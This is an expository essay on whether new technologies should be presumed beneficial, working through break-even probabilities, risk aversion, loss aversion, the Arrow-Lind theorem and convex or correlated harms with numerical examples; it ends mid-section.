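# Large losses, non-linear risk and the presumption that a new technology is beneficial

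## What it means to presume net benefit, and the argument against it

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely consequences, done to inform a decision about it. In the United States, *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* set up an Office of Technology Assessment to give Congress early warning of the "beneficial and adverse impacts" of technologies, as one factor in deciding what to support or regulate. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, took up the work in 2002. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines technology assessment as a balanced analysis of a technology's direct, indirect and delayed effects on society, the environment and the economy.

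Technology assessment is not inherently biased against new technology. The magazine *Resources*, in *The Genie in the Bottle*, said it can speed technology up as well as slow it down, because useful inventions can languish when no private firm stands to profit from them for long. An assessment also doesn't make the decision. GAO's assessments may set out policy options, but they don't recommend one. Legislators still need a rule for what to do when the evidence runs out, which usually happens early with a new technology.

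### Adding up gains and losses

People often start judging whether a technology is worth having by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a new pesticide has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of damage. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 units. On this measure the pesticide is worth having, even though it has a one in ten chance of doing five times as much damage as the good it would otherwise do.

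Cost-benefit analysis compares a project's expected gains and losses in a common unit, usually money. Economists often apply an efficiency test, which a project passes if the people who gain would pay more for it than the people who lose would demand for accepting it. If commuters would pay $60 million for a highway and the households in its path would want $80 million, the highway fails the test.

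In the National Research Council's *Technology* (1969), a National Academy of Sciences panel accepted computing net social benefit only as a rough first approach. The panel found no agreed way to subtract one group's pains from another group's pleasures. It also pointed out that people support progressive taxation and public housing because these redistribute resources, whether or not they are efficient, so failing an efficiency test does not settle whether a project is wrong. These problems arise even without considering catastrophe, but the argument against presuming net benefit doesn't depend on them. It holds even if gains and losses can be measured on a single agreed scale.

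### Three claims that are easy to run together

"This technology is beneficial" is a claim about the world that evidence can support or count against. "Beneficial" can mean that the technology will probably turn out well or that its expected value is positive, and a technology can meet one of these conditions while falling far short of the other.

The presumption of net benefit is a default rule for people who don't yet know whether a technology is beneficial. They treat it as doing more good than harm until someone shows otherwise. The 1969 panel thought the United States had followed this rule. In its view, the burden of uncertainty had fallen on the challengers, and people had presumed that any bad effects would prove either manageable or too minor to justify interfering. *The Burden of Proof*, in Chemical Engineering and News, used a courtroom phrase for the same habit, calling technology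 "innocent until proved guilty".

The opposite default is to presume that a new technology is harmful until someone shows otherwise. This default appears in the strictest versions of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proven the harm. Someone who rejects the presumption of net benefit can also reject this one and ask for an estimate in each case.

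The policy analyst Adam Thierer made the best-known modern defence of a permissive default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that governments should allow experiments with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will bring serious harm, and deal with any problems later. His reasons were partly that people learn through trial and error, and partly that nobody sees the benefits a restriction prevents. For example, the rules barred commercial use of the internet until around 1990. The people who imposed the ban probably meant well, but they had no way to list the benefits it was preventing.

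Thierer's position is more modest than the slogan "permissionless innovation" suggests. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (2017), on the blog Technology Liberation Front, observes that many who use the phrase mean little more than "don't rush to regulate". And according to Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer accepts precautions where regulators can make the case that a development could have irreversible, immediate and catastrophic consequences. He also doesn't need every technology to be good. If most are good, a permissive default can do well overall, but that depends heavily on people noticing the bad ones and being able to fix them cheaply.

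Both defaults have supporters in the politics of AI. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) contrasted an American "try-first" philosophy with a European "regulate-first" one, which he said treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent". Eight months later, the Washington Examiner opinion column *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) complained that some Trump administration officials now wanted AI regulated "like an FDA drug", whose maker has to persuade the regulator before selling it.

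### The break-even probability

How sure does one have to be that a technology will turn out well? The simplest case has two outcomes. With probability $p$ the technology goes wrong and causes a loss $L$; otherwise it produces a gain $G$. Both amounts are measured against going without the technology. The expected value is

$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L.$$

Setting this to zero gives $G = p\,(G+L)$, and so

$$p^* = \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

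The break-even probability $p^*$ is the probability of the bad outcome at which expected gain equals expected loss. The technology is worth having in expectation only if the bad outcome's probability is below $p^*$.

| Size of the loss | Break-even probability | Chance of a good outcome needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $L = G$ | 50% | 50% |
| $L = 99G$ | 1% | 99% |
| $L = 999G$ | 0.1% | 99.9% |

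In the middle row, where the possible loss is $99G$, a technology with a 98% chance of turning out well has an expected value of $0.98G - 0.02 \times 99G = -G$. If the chance rises to 99.5%, the expected value becomes $+0.5G$. In ordinary conversation, people would call both technologies "almost certainly fine".

So far this is ordinary expected-value reasoning, which gives a loss the same weight as a gain of equal size. If going without the technology carries its own risk of catastrophe, averting that catastrophe belongs in $G$, and $p^*$ rises again. A technology that prevents a disaster as large as the one it might cause has a break-even probability near 50%.

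The essayist Brian Tomasik used this kind of reasoning to reach a cautious conclusion without any special rule about precaution. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, he wrote that molecular nanotechnology could serve people for billions of years if it works, so there is no hurry, whereas the damage might last indefinitely if it goes wrong. His conclusion depends on assuming that delay does almost no harm, which people who are poor or ill in the meantime could reasonably dispute.

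### The argument in four premises

The break-even formula shows what someone would need to know. The argument against the presumption says that, for some technologies, nobody knows it:

1. The worst outcome is far larger than the typical gain.
2. Nobody can show that the probability of that outcome lies below break-even.
3. The usual evidence, averages and past successes, is weak on exactly that probability.
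4. Nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

Therefore, nobody may presume net benefit.

The larger the worst possible loss is relative to the gain, the stronger the evidence a defender of the technology needs. If the loss equals the gain, the defender has to show that the probability of disaster is below one half, and everyday experience may be enough for that. If the loss is 999 times the gain, the probability has to be shown to be below one in a thousand.

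The Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation* supports the second premise, even though it defends innovators against demands that they prove their products safe. It argues that such proof doesn't exist, and says the Institute had never seen an advance analysis that could justify saying a project held no excessive danger. It concludes that a strict demand for proof would stop many worthwhile projects, and gives aspirin as an example of a drug that might not win approval today. But the lack of such proof also weakens the case for presuming safety when the possible loss is enormous.

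Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, makes a similar point from the other side of the debate. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016), he notes that risk assessments of energy, chemicals and genetic modification often depend heavily on their starting assumptions, which can differ radically between equally authoritative studies. Suppose one respectable study puts the chance of disaster at 0.05% and another at 2%. Both estimates would lead to the same decision if the break-even probability were 50%, but to opposite decisions if it were 1%.

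A good record is weaker evidence of net benefit than one might hope. If $L$ is still $99G$ and each use of the technology has a 2% chance of disaster, twice the break-even level, then every use loses $G$ in expectation. Yet the chance that fifty independent uses all go well is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%.

Defenders can reply that society will discover problems and adjust, which is Thierer's policy of dealing with them later. The fourth premise rules this out. Without that premise the argument is much weaker, because what society learns from a large mistake might justify it if the mistake can be corrected. Correction can fail even when the damage itself is not permanent. The National Research Council panel warned that by the time harm becomes evident, producers and consumers may depend on a technology so heavily that changing it is politically very difficult or very expensive.

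Thierer's exception for irreversible catastrophe doesn't fully resolve the disagreement. It applies when regulators can make their case, but the second premise describes a situation in which the probability is too uncertain for either side to make one. Whoever carries the burden of proof then loses by default, so the two sides still disagree about who should carry it.

The conclusion also doesn't rule out going ahead, since someone could accept all four premises and still do so on the best available estimate. Nor do the premises show that the probability of disaster lies above break-even, so they don't justify presuming harm. Tomasik's example of two lightly tested pesticides shows what information a presumption of harm discards. If one has a 0.9 chance of causing cancer and the other 0.4, assuming the worst treats both as certain to cause it, and a regulator would police them equally. Presuming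 that both are safe discards the same information. The 1969 panel rejected both presumptions for pesticides. Banning each use until its benefits demonstrably outweighed its suspected dangers would have been extremely costly, and allowing each use until someone proved the reverse meant taking "rather frightening chances with man's future".

### What strengthens each premise

Four further ideas often appear alongside this argument, and writers tend to treat them as the same point, but each mainly concerns a different premise.

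If value is non-linear, a loss can matter more than in proportion to its size, which supports the premise about the worst outcome. The Hudson Institute compared killing everyone in the next generation with killing 0.1% of each of the next thousand generations. With a constant population, both kill the same number of people, but the first would end human history, while the second might never show up in the statistics. Someone who counts only deaths will set $L$ too low in the first case and therefore set the break-even probability too high.

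A probability distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the total or the average. Fat tails support the premise that nobody can show the probability of a large loss to be low enough, because the outcomes that matter most may be missing from the data. They also make averages unreliable, which is relevant to the premise about evidence.

Convex harm rises more than proportionally with exposure. If harm grows with the square of use, ten times the use brings a hundred times the harm, so a clean record from the early years is a poor guide to later harm. Use can grow quickly. The National Research Council panel counted barely 100,000 television sets in use in the United States in 1948, a million a year later and 50 million a decade after that. It advised assessors to imagine a technology's use multiplied by ten, a thousand or a million instead of routinely assuming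 linear growth, and suggested that foreseeing the full range of possibilities may matter more than predicting the most likely one.

An irreversible loss is one that people cannot undo, or can undo only at a cost comparable to the loss. This definition restates the premise about correction as a property of the outcome. Irreversibility comes in degrees. In the panel's example, a polluted lake is harder to restore than a polluted river.

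None of these ideas requires giving up expected value. Non-linear value changes the numbers that go into the sum, convex harm and fat tails change how one should estimate them, and irreversibility adds a loss that a careless analyst leaves out. One has to abandon expected value only if one takes the second premise to mean that there is no probability to put into the formula. Tomasik would resist that reading. He grants that rough probabilities are somewhat arbitrary, but argues that assuming one particular outcome is more arbitrary. Stirling holds that the single-number method doesn't apply under some kinds of uncertainty.

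People who agree with Stirling on this point need another way to choose. One candidate is maximin, which ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin has well-known problems, but they don't help defend the presumption of net benefit against the break-even version of the argument, because that version doesn't use maximin.

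## When a loss counts for more than an equal gain

In the break-even formula, a loss of 10 units cancels a gain of 10. That is usually wrong if the units are dollars, because a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra unit of consumption adds less to a person's well-being, or utility, than the one before it. Someone who loses a thousand dollars has to give up things they cared about enough to buy, which matter more to them than whatever they would have bought with an extra thousand. An even bet for equal sums therefore lowers a person's expected utility.

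### The halving gamble

Economists usually express this with the function

$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\quad(\gamma\neq 1),\qquad u(c)=\log c\quad(\gamma=1),$$

where $c$ is consumption and γ, the risk aversion coefficient, is a number for how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ = 1 and a quarter as much if γ = 2. If γ = 0 it keeps its full value, and utility is just money.

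Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of halving a person's consumption and otherwise multiplies it by $k$. How large does $k$ have to be to make up for the risk? Set current consumption to 1. With logarithmic utility the person breaks even when

$$\tfrac12\log\tfrac12+\tfrac12\log k=\log 1=0,$$

which gives $k=2$. With γ = 2 the function becomes $u(c)=-1/c$, and the condition is

$$\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12\left(-\tfrac1k\right)=-1.$$

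The first term already equals −1, so $1/k$ would have to be zero, and no finite gain is large enough. This happens because the utility function has a ceiling of 0. The person starts at a utility of −1, so they will always gain less than 1, however rich they become, but halving their consumption lowers their utility by exactly 1. Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction, that every γ above 1 produces such a ceiling.

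The break-even probability still works here, as long as gain and loss are both measured in utility.

| γ | Multiple of consumption needed to offset an even chance of halving | Break-even probability of halving, if the good outcome doubles consumption | The same, if the good outcome is unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 41% | 71% |
| 2 | none is enough | 33% | 50% |
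| 3 | none is enough | 20% | 25% |

The result for γ = 2 holds only when the chance of halving consumption is at least 50%. If the chance is 40%, tripling consumption is enough to offset the risk.

The asymmetry also depends on how much of a person's consumption is at stake. With γ = 2, offsetting an even chance of losing 1% takes an equal chance of gaining about 1.02%, which is almost the same amount. Offsetting a 10% loss at the same odds takes a 12.5% gain, and offsetting a 40% loss takes a 200% gain. Diminishing marginal utility therefore adds little to the case against presuming that an ordinary consumer product is beneficial, but it adds a lot when the bad outcome would take away a large share of what people live on.

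Nobody knows γ precisely. The chapter on uncertainty in the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* cites estimates of about 1 from experiments and about 1.5 from a study of British insurance markets, and adds that individuals making private decisions often behave as if γ were above 10. At the low end of that range, a doubling would be enough to offset the loss in the halving gamble, while at the high end no gain would be enough, so an argument that works only at γ = 2 is weak.

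Even a low γ can change a decision. In one of the OECD's examples, households consume 100 units in a normal year and 10 in a flood, and the chance of a flood is 20%, so the expected damage is 18 units. With γ = 1.2, the households would give up 42.5 units to eliminate the risk, because the flood takes away the units they need most. An analyst who counted only expected damage would value flood protection at less than half its worth to them.

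Curvature can favour a technology too. The OECD describes a farmer who earns £5,000 in a dry year and £4,000 in a flood year. Flood defences would cost him £100 in dry years and save him £350 in flood years, which come one year in five. On average he would lose £10 a year. But the defences pay off in the years when he is poorer, so by the OECD's calculation they are worth having once γ reaches about 0.9. Risk aversion therefore favours technologies that work like insurance, such as a vaccine or a drought-resistant crop, and counts against those that do badly in bad times.

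### Loss aversion is something else

People often support the same conclusion with a psychological finding. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. The number λ measures the strength of this loss aversion. If λ = 2, losing $100 feels as bad as gaining $200 feels good, and a person turns down a 50–50 bet unless the prize is at least twice the stake.

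Diminishing marginal utility has almost no effect on small bets, as the 1% example shows. Loss aversion still affects them because it comes from a kink in the value function at the reference point, and even a $10 bet has possible outcomes on both sides of it.

The loss-aversion coefficient that many analysts still use, λ = 2.25, is the median from a 1992 experiment with 25 graduate students, as Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*. They collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and, in the published version (2024), reported a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. This appears to support the original finding, but an earlier group of researchers got an average of only 1.31 when they reanalysed the raw data behind 19 estimates with a single model.

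A more serious challenge is that the results depend on who the subjects are. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Among students at the University of Pittsburgh, 28% took the bet, compared with 60% of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Economists who tried to predict the results were about right on the students but guessed 30% for the public. Only 39% of the public preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, so they didn't simply enjoy gambling. Using longer sequences of questions that separate λ from the curvature of utility, Chapman and colleagues concluded that about half of Americans are loss tolerant, meaning that they give losses less weight than equal gains.

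The disagreement may come partly from the choices experimenters offered. Chapman and colleagues note that one earlier survey of the general public, which found high loss aversion, gave people 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average. A very loss-tolerant person therefore had no way to show that tolerance. The researchers' own results still support Kahneman and Tversky's broader idea that people treat gains and losses differently, but the claim that nearly everyone gives losses more weight has held up less well.

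Even if everyone had λ = 2, doubling losses would be a poor basis for policy. Suppose a new drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and cause 600 through side effects. A regulator who doubles all losses would reject it, because the 600 deaths count as 1,200. If the drug were already on the market, the same regulator would keep it, because withdrawing it would save 600 lives but lose 1,000, which count as 2,000. The deaths are the same in both cases, and only the starting point differs. Such a rule protects whatever is already in place, including dangerous technologies that people adopted long ago. Diminishing marginal utility doesn't produce this reversal, because it depends only on the outcomes and not on which one came first.

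The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that loss aversion helps explain why strong versions of the precautionary principle appeal to people. In his account, people notice what a new technology might take from them and overlook the benefits they forgo without it. He gives the example of slow drug approval, which protects patients from badly tested medicines but also keeps good ones from them.

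If losing a home hurts more than never having had one, the extra distress is real and belongs in $L$, but an assessor should estimate it and add it once. Doubling every loss would also inflate losses that nobody experiences as losses, and Chapman and colleagues' results leave it unclear whose λ the assessor should use.

### Why a government might ignore risk

A society may have little reason to fear a large loss that one of its members would be right to fear. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind concluded that, under certain conditions, a government can judge a project by its expected value alone, without adjusting for risk as private investors do. Their reason, in a passage quoted in Gardner's *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (1979), is that the government "distributes the risk associated with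 any investment among a large number of people". The theorem doesn't rely on the separate argument that a government owns many projects whose gains and losses cancel out.

The mathematics is short if γ = 2. A person who consumes $c$ and faces an even chance of gaining or losing $x$ would pay exactly $x^2/c$ to avoid the bet. Let a project gain or lose $X$ in total, shared equally among $n$ people, so that $x=X/n$. The cost of the risk to all of them together is

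$$n\cdot\frac{(X/n)^2}{c}=\frac{X^2}{nc},$$

which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

Suppose a project will gain or lose $10 million in a place where everyone consumes $40,000 a year. If 1,000 people share it, each stands to gain or lose $10,000 and would pay $2,500 to avoid the risk, or $2.5 million in total. If a million people share it, each stands to gain or lose $10 and would pay a quarter of a cent, or $2,500 in total, which a government could reasonably ignore.

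Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, list the conditions behind this result. The government collects all the benefits, pays all the costs and passes the net result on through taxes. The project's returns are independent of what people would have earned without it. Each person's share of the project shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

The last condition fails when one event strikes everyone. Suppose the event either gives every person $10,000 or takes $10,000 from every person, however large the population is. Each person would still pay $2,500 to avoid it, so a million people would pay $2.5 billion. The total loss grows in proportion to the population, so adding people doesn't reduce each person's share. Foldes and Rees make the same point about public goods, whose benefits grow with the population instead of being divided among it. A catastrophe works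 the same way, except that it brings harm instead of benefits.

Independence usually fails as well. Losses from a disaster big enough to lower national income fall, by definition, when people are poorer. So do losses from correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause. Arrow and Lind said that their result needs returns that are independent of the rest of national income, but Gollier (2023), in *The welfare cost of ignoring the beta*, complains that most people forgot this condition. By his count, France was the only country that required officials to adjust the discount rate, the rate at which they mark down future benefits, to the risk of each project. He estimates that using one rate for all projects reduces welfare as much as a permanent 15% to 45% cut in consumption would. Those figures come from a model with rare economic disasters and γ = 3, so the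 direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

*Global Environmental Risks* (1998) describes the same limit in farming. For centuries farmers have managed drought and frost by holding land in different places, forming cooperatives and buying insurance. These methods work because farmers in one valley can help when bad weather hits the next, but a change in the whole planet's atmosphere can harm every valley at once and leave no neighbour able to help.

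### Who gains, who loses, and in what

So far we have assumed that the same typical person faces both the possible gain and the possible loss. Real technologies often help some people and harm others, and then a loss can count for the same as an equal gain, or even for less.

The curvature that magnifies losses can also magnify gains when they go to the very poor. Suppose a technology will either give $500 to someone who lives on $1,000 a year or take $10,000 from someone who lives on $40,000. In money, the break-even probability of the bad outcome is under 5%. In utility, it is 58% with γ = 1 and 98% with γ = 2. The utility figures require comparing one person's utility with another's, which the 1969 National Academy of Sciences panel thought nobody had an agreed way to do. Sunstein gives genetically modified food as a real case, because poor people are the most likely to benefit from cheaper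 and healthier crops. He also notes that climate change may hit poor countries hardest, which strengthens the case for precaution against it. If the same poor people stand to gain and to lose, the full asymmetry returns. With this utility function, someone on $1,000 a year still needs an even chance of at least doubling their income to accept an even chance of halving it.

Poverty matters differently when the bad outcome is death. Jones observes that poor people would accept larger risks to their lives for a higher standard of living. He values a year of life for an average American at about six times a year's consumption. With that figure and γ = 2, a person who consumes $40,000 a year would accept up to a 7.7% risk of death to double their consumption, and a person who consumes $10,000 would accept up to 40%.

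When the gain is extra years of life, the asymmetry disappears. Suppose a patient with forty years left considers an operation that will either add forty more or kill her at once. If every year counts equally, she breaks even at a 50% probability of death, whether she is rich or poor. Jones writes that gains in survival are "in the same units" as the risk of death, so a ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit them. If she cares less about distant years, the break-even probability is lower. It is also lower, whatever the value of γ, if a technology could lead to the loss of many more lives than it would save.

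A large total loss that falls on few people is the hardest of these cases to generalize about, because the answer depends on whether anyone compensates them. If a dam failure costs 1,000 households $20,000 each, half of their consumption, and a million taxpayers pay $20 each to cover the damage, Arrow and Lind's reasoning applies and the asymmetry nearly disappears. Without compensation, and with γ = 2, the same $20 million does twice as much harm as it would if everyone shared it. If the households lose 90% of their consumption, each dollar lost does ten times as much harm as a dollar of the shared loss. Foldes and Rees note that Arrow and Lind assumed full compensation while admitting that it was unrealistic. Compensation also can't reach people the accident kills, and it requires many other people who can still afford to pay.

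## When harm grows faster than exposure

Diminishing marginal utility concerns how much a loss matters to the people who suffer it. The size of the loss depends on exposure, meaning the amount of whatever does the damage, such as the dose of a chemical, the weight on a road or the number of people using a product. When harm is convex, doubling the exposure more than doubles the harm. Most adults can safely take twenty paracetamol tablets over ten days, but taking all twenty at once can severely damage the liver.

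### Why average exposure gives the wrong answer

Suppose harm is the square of the dose. Someone who gets a dose of 5 every day suffers a daily harm of 25. Someone who gets 0 on half the days and 10 on the other half has the same average dose, but suffers harms of 0 and 100, which average 50. An assessor who calculated the second person's harm from the average dose would get 25, half the true figure.

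This happens with every convex curve. A harm function $f$ is convex over a range if, for any two exposures in that range, the average of the two harms is at least as large as the harm at the average exposure. The general result is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. For an exposure $X$ that varies at random,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)]\ \ge\ f(\mathbb{E}[X]),$$

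where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the possibilities. To prove it for a smooth curve, draw the straight line that touches the curve at the average exposure $m$. A convex curve never dips below such a line, so at every exposure $x$

$$f(x)\ \ge\ f(m)+f'(m)\,(x-m).$$

Now average both sides. The exposures above $m$ cancel those below it, so the last term disappears and leaves the inequality.

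When harm is the square of exposure, the average harm is exactly $m^2$ plus the variance of the exposure. Doses that alternate between 4 and 6 have a variance of 1, so their average harm is 26. Doses that alternate between 0 and 10 have a variance of 25, which gives the average harm of 50 above.

*Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) gives an invented example from public finance. A government expects unemployment to average 9% and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If those two rates are equally likely, unemployment still averages 9%, but the average deficit is 312.5 billion, which is 112.5 billion more than the government forecast.

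Crop losses from heat can grow faster than exposure. *Evidence of sweet corn yield losses from rising temperatures* (Dhaliwal and Williams, 2022) analysed 16,040 fields over 27 years and found that temperatures above 30°C reduced yields. During flowering, each degree day above 30°C (one degree of excess for one day) reduced the yield of rainfed fields by 2%. On that estimate, ten flowering days at a steady 29°C would do no damage of this kind. Five days at 26°C and five at 32°C have the same average temperature, but they add up to ten degree days above 30°C, which would reduce the yield by nearly a fifth.

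### Thresholds and small pilots

The corn curve has a threshold, a level of exposure below which there is little or no harm. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which the change keeps itself going. A lake can absorb fertiliser for decades and stay clear, then turn green within a few seasons, and it may stay green even after farmers cut back.

When harm grows faster than exposure, a small pilot can look safe even if full deployment would not be. Suppose a product would injure 10,000 people a year at full scale, and injuries grow with the square of the number of users. A pilot with 1% of the users would injure about one person a year, since 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. An assessor who assumed that harm was proportional to use would multiply by 100 and predict 100 injuries a year at full scale, a hundredth of the real number. The assessor might also attribute the single injury to bad luck.

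With a sharp threshold, the pilot may show no harm. If a river can dilute the waste from twenty factories but not from thirty, one factory will do no visible harm. Running the pilot for longer doesn't help, because the harm depends on how many factories there are, not on how long one has operated.

A better pilot reproduces the concentration that might cause the harm. A city that wants to know whether delivery robots will block its pavements could put 500 of them in one district instead of scattering them across the city. This works only for local harms. A pilot in one district cannot show whether a national power grid could carry the load if every district adopted the technology.

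### One large stone or many pebbles

Taleb, a former options trader, and Douady, a mathematician, used this kind of curve to explain fragility. They formally define something as fragile if its expected losses beyond a chosen breaking point grow when its circumstances become more variable. They proved that an object becomes more fragile to a stress when its harm is convex in the range where the stress is severe. (They count harm as a negative number, so they call the curve concave.) For most purposes, calling something "fragile" therefore means that its harm is convex in the stress.

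Taleb (2012) uses an old rabbinical story to illustrate how harm can grow faster than exposure in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*. A king swears to crush his son with a large stone, then regrets it. His adviser suggests breaking the stone into pebbles and pelting the son with them, which would keep the oath and spare him. If harm equals the square of weight in kilograms, a 10-kilogram stone does 100 units of harm, while a thousand 10-gram pebbles do 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 units in total.

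Taleb and Douady also give a reason to expect convexity in anything that has lasted. Small shocks are far more common than large ones. If a one-millimetre drop did a proportional share of the damage of a thirty-foot fall, about 9,000 such drops would do as much damage as the fall, and a person would die within hours from walking around and touching things. Because people survive, small shocks must do disproportionately little harm.

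This argument works well for stresses that an object has already undergone many times, but it is weaker for new technologies. The harm from a new chemical may be proportional to the dose and still go unnoticed if it takes years to appear. The body may also repair small injuries between shocks, in which case the timing of the shocks matters as well as their size.

One can test for convexity without knowing how likely any shock is. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, measure local fragility as

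$$F(x,\lambda)=\frac{f(x+\lambda)+f(x-\lambda)}{2}-f(x),$$

which is the average response to a high and a low dose, minus the response to the dose in between. If $f$ measures harm, a positive $F$ means that variation makes things worse. In the deficit example $F$ is 112.5 billion. Taleb and Douady suggest the same check for a bank that has calculated its losses if the stock market falls 15%. The bank should repeat the calculation for falls of 10% and 20%, and worry if the larger fall adds more to its losses than the smaller one takes away.

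The test is useful when nobody can estimate a technology's probability of disaster, but it can't substitute for knowing that probability. A large shock could be disproportionately bad whether its probability is above or below break-even. The test can also miss a threshold. If harm is zero up to an exposure of 10 and severe beyond it, comparing exposures of 2, 5 and 8 gives $F=0$.

### A thousand separate failures or one shared failure

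When harm grows faster than the number of failures, correlated failures do more harm on average than independent ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 systems, such as hospital record systems, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, an average of 10 fail each year. If all 1,000 depend on one shared component with a 1% chance of failing, in most years none fail and occasionally all of them do, but the average is still 10.

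Let $N$ be the number of failures, and suppose harm is $N^2$. Expected harm is the square of the average plus the variance. For independent systems the variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, so

$$\mathbb{E}[N^2]=10^2+9.9\approx 110.$$

With the shared component,

$$\mathbb{E}[N^2]=0.01\times 1{,}000^2=10{,}000.$$

Expected harm is about ninety times higher, even though the average number of failures is the same. Partial correlation also raises expected harm. If every pair of systems has the same correlation $\rho$, the variance of the number of failures becomes $9.9\,(1+999\rho)$.

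| Correlation between any two systems | Average failures | Expected harm when harm is $N^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 209 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,099 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in most records, nearly doubles the expected harm.

One reason harm might grow with the square of the number of failures is that repairs queue up. If a single crew can fix one system a day, ten failures cause 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 days of lost service. A thousand failures cause 500,500 days, which is about half of 1,000². Another reason is that a hospital that fails can send its patients to a neighbour only if the neighbour is still working.

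The shared component may look better until it fails. It has a 60% chance of running for fifty years without a failure, whereas the thousand independent systems would have a year without a failure only about once in 23,000 years. Someone who judged the two arrangements by how often anything went wrong would usually prefer the shared component, even though its expected harm is ninety times as great.

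A shared component can still be the right choice if it is reliable enough. To match the independent systems, it needs a yearly failure probability of about 0.011% instead of 1%. That may be achievable, because engineers can concentrate on one component the resources they would otherwise have divided among a thousand. The comparison also assumes that the separate systems are independent. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Taleb and co-authors, gives the 2008 financial crash as a case in which firms had become so interdependent that local shocks spread. Companies that build their products on the same AI model similarly share a component.

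### Harm that doesn't curve, and benefits that do

Many harms grow roughly in proportion to exposure. Twice as many ladders in use probably means twice as many falls, because one person's fall doesn't make another's worse. In such cases the harm seen in a pilot can be scaled up to estimate the harm from wider use, and a fault shared by every ladder does no more expected harm than separate faults that cause the same average number of falls.

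Other harms level off. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (Taleb, 2018) describes S-shaped dose-response curves, which are convex at low doses and flatten as they approach a ceiling. If a fall is already high enough to shatter a cup, a higher one does no more damage. Near the ceiling, Jensen's inequality reverses, so variation reduces average harm. Taleb and West class bounded S-shaped responses as benign because the ceiling keeps extreme stresses from producing equally extreme outcomes. This is less reassuring when the ceiling is high. A threat to everyone in a city still needs attention, even though deaths can't exceed the city's population.

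Shared components can be safer than separate ones when harm levels off as failures increase. Suppose 1,000 servers each hold a copy of the same secret, and a single leak does all the damage. A leak is almost certain if each server has an independent 1% chance of leaking, but the chance is only 1% if the servers all depend on one component that has a 1% chance of failing. Whether separate systems are better therefore depends on how much harm a second failure adds to the first.

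Adaptation can also flatten a convex curve. In Dhaliwal and Williams's data, each degree day above 30°C during flowering reduced yields in irrigated fields by only 0.5%, a quarter of the loss in rainfed fields. Ten degree days would reduce an irrigated crop by about 5%. This is strong evidence that people can reduce this kind of harm, although irrigated and rainfed fields may differ in other ways. Irrigation also costs money and needs water in hot years, when water may be scarce. Protection can also move a threshold without removing it. Taleb and Douady note that bridges and nuclear plants withstand stress up to a certain level and may collapse beyond it, which makes them especially sensitive to errors in estimating those stresses.

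Benefits can be convex as well. Ten telephone users can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950, so ten times as many users have 110 times as many possible connections. A small pilot of the telephone would have badly understated its value. Taleb and West argue that if a cancer drug's effect is convex in the dose, alternating between 120% and 80% of the usual dose will work better than a steady dose with the same total. Anyone who assumes convex harm but linear benefits has to justify both assumptions.

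If the harm is convex but the benefit is not, the usual conclusion is a limit on scale rather than a ban. Suppose each unit of a technology brings 10 units of benefit, and total harm is the square of the number of units. One unit brings a net gain of 9, and five units bring the largest possible net gain, 25. At ten units the net gain is zero, and at twenty there is a net loss of 200. Whether the technology is beneficial therefore depends on how much of it there will be.

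### How to find the shape of the curve

Taleb says the analysis can't apply unless the response can be expressed as a number, so an analyst first needs a measurable harm. The analyst then needs to measure that harm at several levels of exposure, because a straight line fits any two points.

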